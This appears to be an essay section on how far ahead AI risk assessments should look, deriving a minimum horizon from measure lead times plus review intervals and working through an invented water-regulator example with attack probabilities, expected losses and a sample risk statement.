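Suppose a protective measure has a lead time of L years and the next review is R years away. If the assessors start the measure now, it will be working in year L. If they leave the decision to the next review, it can't be working before year L + R.

Harm that comes before year L is too early for this measure in either case. The next review can still deal with harm that comes after year L + R. Between those two dates, only a decision made now can help, so an assessor who stops looking before year L + R will miss part of what the decision affects. With several measures under consideration, the longest lead time sets the minimum:

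$$T_{\min} = L_{\max} + R.$$

The closest precedent is the European Environment Agency's *European Climate Risk Assessment* (2024), which covers 36 major risks. The agency gave each risk a "policy horizon", meaning how far ahead policymakers need to look when making decisions today. This depends on how long protective measures take to put in place and how long decisions remain hard to reverse. Experts rated the severity of each risk for the period up to 2040, the middle of the century and the end of the century, then generally took the highest urgency score within the policy horizon. A risk that is moderate today can therefore need urgent action if the protection takes decades to build.

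*Rethinking adaptation for a +4°C world* (2011) similarly defines the lifetime of a decision as its lead time plus the time its consequences last. Neither method adds the interval to the next review. Adding a few years hardly matters for a sea wall that takes 30 years, but the review interval matters for AI. Anthropic needed about seven and a half months to meet its goal for testing its weapons filters. With six months between reports, the minimum activity period for that measure would be thirteen and a half months, more than twice the period a six-month rating covers. R should also run until the next review can lead to a decision, which may be months after the review begins.

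Some measures take far longer. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) expects that protecting AI software from the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, concentrates on measures that developers can add to their current methods, because very capable AI might arrive soon. Quicker measures shorten the minimum period, but an assessor shouldn't ignore a slow measure just to make the period shorter.

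The minimum is only a guide to how far ahead to look. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, AI that changes faster than people can respond isn't necessarily unsafe, since a developer may hold a new model back until better controls are ready.

### When to look further ahead

The rule assumes that people can still change course at the next review. When a developer publishes a model's weights, no later review can undo the release, so R has no upper limit. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Tiers* that new techniques and surrounding tools could make an old model dangerous long after its release. An assessor of published weights should therefore set no end date, and describe what people could do with the model as those tools improve. The consequence window for permanent harm should also have no end.

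Long commitments also lengthen the horizon an assessment needs. If a hospital signs a seven-year contract for an AI system and would need two years to replace it, the assessment should cover nine years.

For harm that accumulates, the assessment period has to reach the point where the harm becomes serious. Suppose AI displaces 1% of a country's workers each year, the government considers 10% serious, and a retraining programme takes four years to set up. With yearly reviews, the minimum period is five years, but AI would have displaced only 5% of workers by then. An assessor who looked ten years ahead would see that work on the programme has to start by year six. Sarma and colleagues would let governments wait for signs in the labour market before expanding help for workers. Because retraining capacity and better unemployment insurance take years of legislative and administrative work, as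 they note, a government that also waited to begin that work would have nothing ready to expand.

### A water regulator in December 2026

This example and its numbers are invented. A national water regulator reviews AI risks every December. It is considering whether to require manual backup controls at large treatment plants, so that staff could keep the water safe if an attacker took over the computers. Installing the controls at all of these plants takes three years. Adding the year until the next review gives a minimum activity period of four years, to December 2030.

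The regulator is worried about AI that could break into a well-defended plant without expert help. Its advisers think such AI is 10% likely to exist by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2040. The table spreads the probability evenly between those dates.

| Work starts | Controls are ready | Chance that the AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | December 2029 | 10% |
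| December 2027 | December 2030 | 23% |
| December 2028 | December 2031 | 37% |
| December 2029 | December 2032 | 50% |

The regulator has to start now to keep its chance of being late near 10%, even though the median date is six years away. If it counted back three years from the median, it would start in December 2029 and have an even chance of being late. The 10% limit is a policy choice. A regulator willing to accept a 25% chance could wait a year and might learn something useful in that time.

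Even if the controls are late, an attack may not happen. Suppose that once the AI exists, the hazard rate of a successful attack is 10% a year until the controls are ready, and that an attack would cost $2 billion. Suppose also that AI-assisted billing fraud already costs customers $20 million a year.

The regulator should rate these harms over more than one period. Two or three periods are enough for most assessments: the time until the next review, the minimum activity period, and, if it is longer, the life of whatever the decision commits people to. In this example, water plants keep their control systems for ten years.

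| Without backup controls | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a successful attack | 0.16% | 2.8% | 26% |
| Expected loss from an attack | $3 million | $57 million | $520 million |
| Loss from fraud | $20 million | $80 million | $200 million |

The order changes just under five years from now, when the expected loss from an attack overtakes the loss from fraud. The regulator should report that date as well as the three ratings, because a harm can rank first between the chosen periods without ranking first for any of them, as the catastrophe did in the earlier example of three harms.

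Fraud still ranks first over four years, but the backup controls are more urgent. If the controls stop every attack once they are ready, starting now leaves a total attack risk of 1.4%, and starting a year later leaves 2.8%. The delay would add about $30 million to the expected loss. The regulator can compare that with what it would save by delaying the spending.

Its finished statement might read:

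> This assessment describes AI models, plant defences and evidence as of December 1, 2026. It covers attacks on large water plants over one, four and ten years, and counts harm for five years after an attack. We chose one year because we will review the rating then, four because backup controls take three years to install and our next review is a year away, and ten because plants keep their control systems that long. We assume that AI able to break into a well-defended plant without expert help is 10% likely by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 90% by the end of 2040. Once it exists, we assume a hazard rate of 10% a year for a successful attack. We also assume that plants keep today's network defences and have no backup controls. The chance of a successful attack is about 0.2% over one year, 3% over four and 26% over ten. The expected loss from fraud is larger than that from attacks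 over periods shorter than about five years, and smaller over longer ones. We recommend starting on backup controls now, because waiting a year would raise the chance that such AI exists before they are ready from 10% to about 23%. This rating expires if any AI model breaks into our test plant without expert help, or if our advisers come to think such a model more than 20% likely by the end of 2029. Otherwise, we will review it in December 2027.

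If the regulator had rated only the coming year, it would have put the risk at 0.2% and called it very low. That rating would have been correct, but it would have given nobody a reason to begin a three-year project.

Repeating the one-year rating wouldn't have helped much either. As long as the AI had not appeared, the rating would stay near 0.2% in December 2027 and 2028, rise to 0.7% in December 2029, and pass 1% only in December 2031. A regulator that waited for the rating to reach 1% would have its controls ready in December 2034. The advisers' dates imply a 60% chance that the AI would arrive before then.

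### Ranking risks by urgency and consequences

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers a way to set priorities without specifying a time period. It rates each situation on two scales, urgency and potential consequences. Urgency is higher when harm is already frequent, spreads fast and leaves little time for effective intervention. Potential consequences depend on how far the harm could reach, how long it would last and whether people could reverse it.

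| | Limited consequences | Wide or lasting consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **More urgent** | Respond quickly and contain the harm | Test and add safeguards before deployment |
| **Less urgent** | Manage routinely and review periodically | Monitor for the long term and adjust early |

This scheme handles slow harm better than a likelihood score does. It includes a separate kind of response for gradual job loss, and it counts how long a harm lasts and how reversible it is, which has much the same effect as using a long consequence window.

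The definition of urgency doesn't mention lead times, though. In December 2026, the AI in the water example doesn't exist and its median date is six years away, so an assessor could reasonably call the risk less urgent and choose long-term monitoring. Another assessor might read "effective intervention" as including the three years needed for installation, and reach the opposite conclusion. The scheme has no numerical thresholds for deciding between them.

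An assessment could better justify its horizon by subtracting the lead time a regulator needs from the time available before the AI system arrives. For example, a regulator might have three years to spare before the median forecast date, but none before the date by which the system is 10% likely to exist, which makes the risk urgent.

### Objections to stating several horizons

The figure "26% over ten years" looks much more exact than the forecast behind it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to keep capability assessments valid for fast-changing systems among the questions that lack consensus. But a decision often needs less precision than the figures suggest. The water regulator mainly has to know whether the AI is more than about 10% likely by the end of 2030, when the controls would be ready if the regulator waited a year. It estimates 23%, so it should start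 now even if the true figure is only half that.

The ten-year figure is less trustworthy and would be better written as "roughly 1 in 4". Caputo and colleagues recommend using scenarios instead of numbers when the error bars on a risk estimate are unacceptably wide. They also suggest safety margins that grow with the severity of the risk and the uncertainty of the measurement.

Another option is to rate confidence separately for each period, as the European Environment Agency does. When experts have low confidence that a risk is critical, however, the agency usually recommends further investigation before specific new action. Copying that practice would be dangerous, because a year of investigation would more than double the water regulator's chance of being late.

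Assessing several horizons also takes more work than assessing one. Most of the extra work is forecasting capabilities and estimating lead times, since the same tests of today's models can be used for every period. If every available measure takes a few weeks to put in place and people can easily undo the harm, one rating over a short horizon is enough. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Corporate Governance Code Guidance* (2024) similarly says that company reports should be proportionate.

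The time an assessment takes may be a bigger problem than its cost. The European climate assessment took a year and a half, which the European Environment Agency considers fast. The length of tasks AI can complete would grow 32-fold in that time at METR's fast rate. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes checking each part of an assessment as often as that part changes. The water regulator could, for example, update installation times once a year and its capability forecast after every major model release.

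A harder objection is that assessors will choose whichever horizon suits them. The FRC's *Going Concern and Viability Statements* examined 27 UK companies that had to state and justify a period in their annual reports for 2020–21. Almost three quarters chose three years. Although 93% gave a reason, the FRC found 30% of the explanations inadequate. Some companies used detailed cash-flow forecasts for longer periods elsewhere in the same accounts. Three had shortened their period because of the pandemic, which told investors less about the companies' long-term prospects when they most needed to know. Two of those three had disclosed serious doubts about whether they could stay in business.

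Requiring an explanation of the period therefore isn't enough. The minimum-period rule limits how short the period can be, and the FRC suggests two further checks that would work for AI. A company should explain any reduction in its period, and the period should be at least as long as its own detailed forecasts. An AI company could still get around the minimum-period rule by leaving a safeguard that takes a long time to put in place off its list of measures, so it should publish the list with the lead times. Assessors can also exaggerate a risk by quoting it only over a long period, and publishing the one-year figure beside it makes that harder.

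Finally, a company might object that a ten-year rating makes it responsible for what competitors, criminals and future governments do. Caputo and colleagues partly agree, pointing out that society accepts the risk from all AI companies together and that governments may be better placed to estimate what malicious groups can do. A company could state its assumptions about those groups and rate its own contribution, leaving a government to estimate the total risk.

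The assessor can also record who is responsible for a risk separately from how large it is. The European Environment Agency labels each climate risk as mainly the EU's responsibility, mainly national or shared, and doesn't use the label as a separate factor in the urgency score. A risk therefore doesn't look less urgent just because the assessor can't control it. But the agency labels most of the 36 risks as shared, and it warns that unclear responsibility can delay action. For the water plants, the assessor should state that the regulator orders the backup controls, the plant owners install them, and AI developers control who can use the dangerous model.
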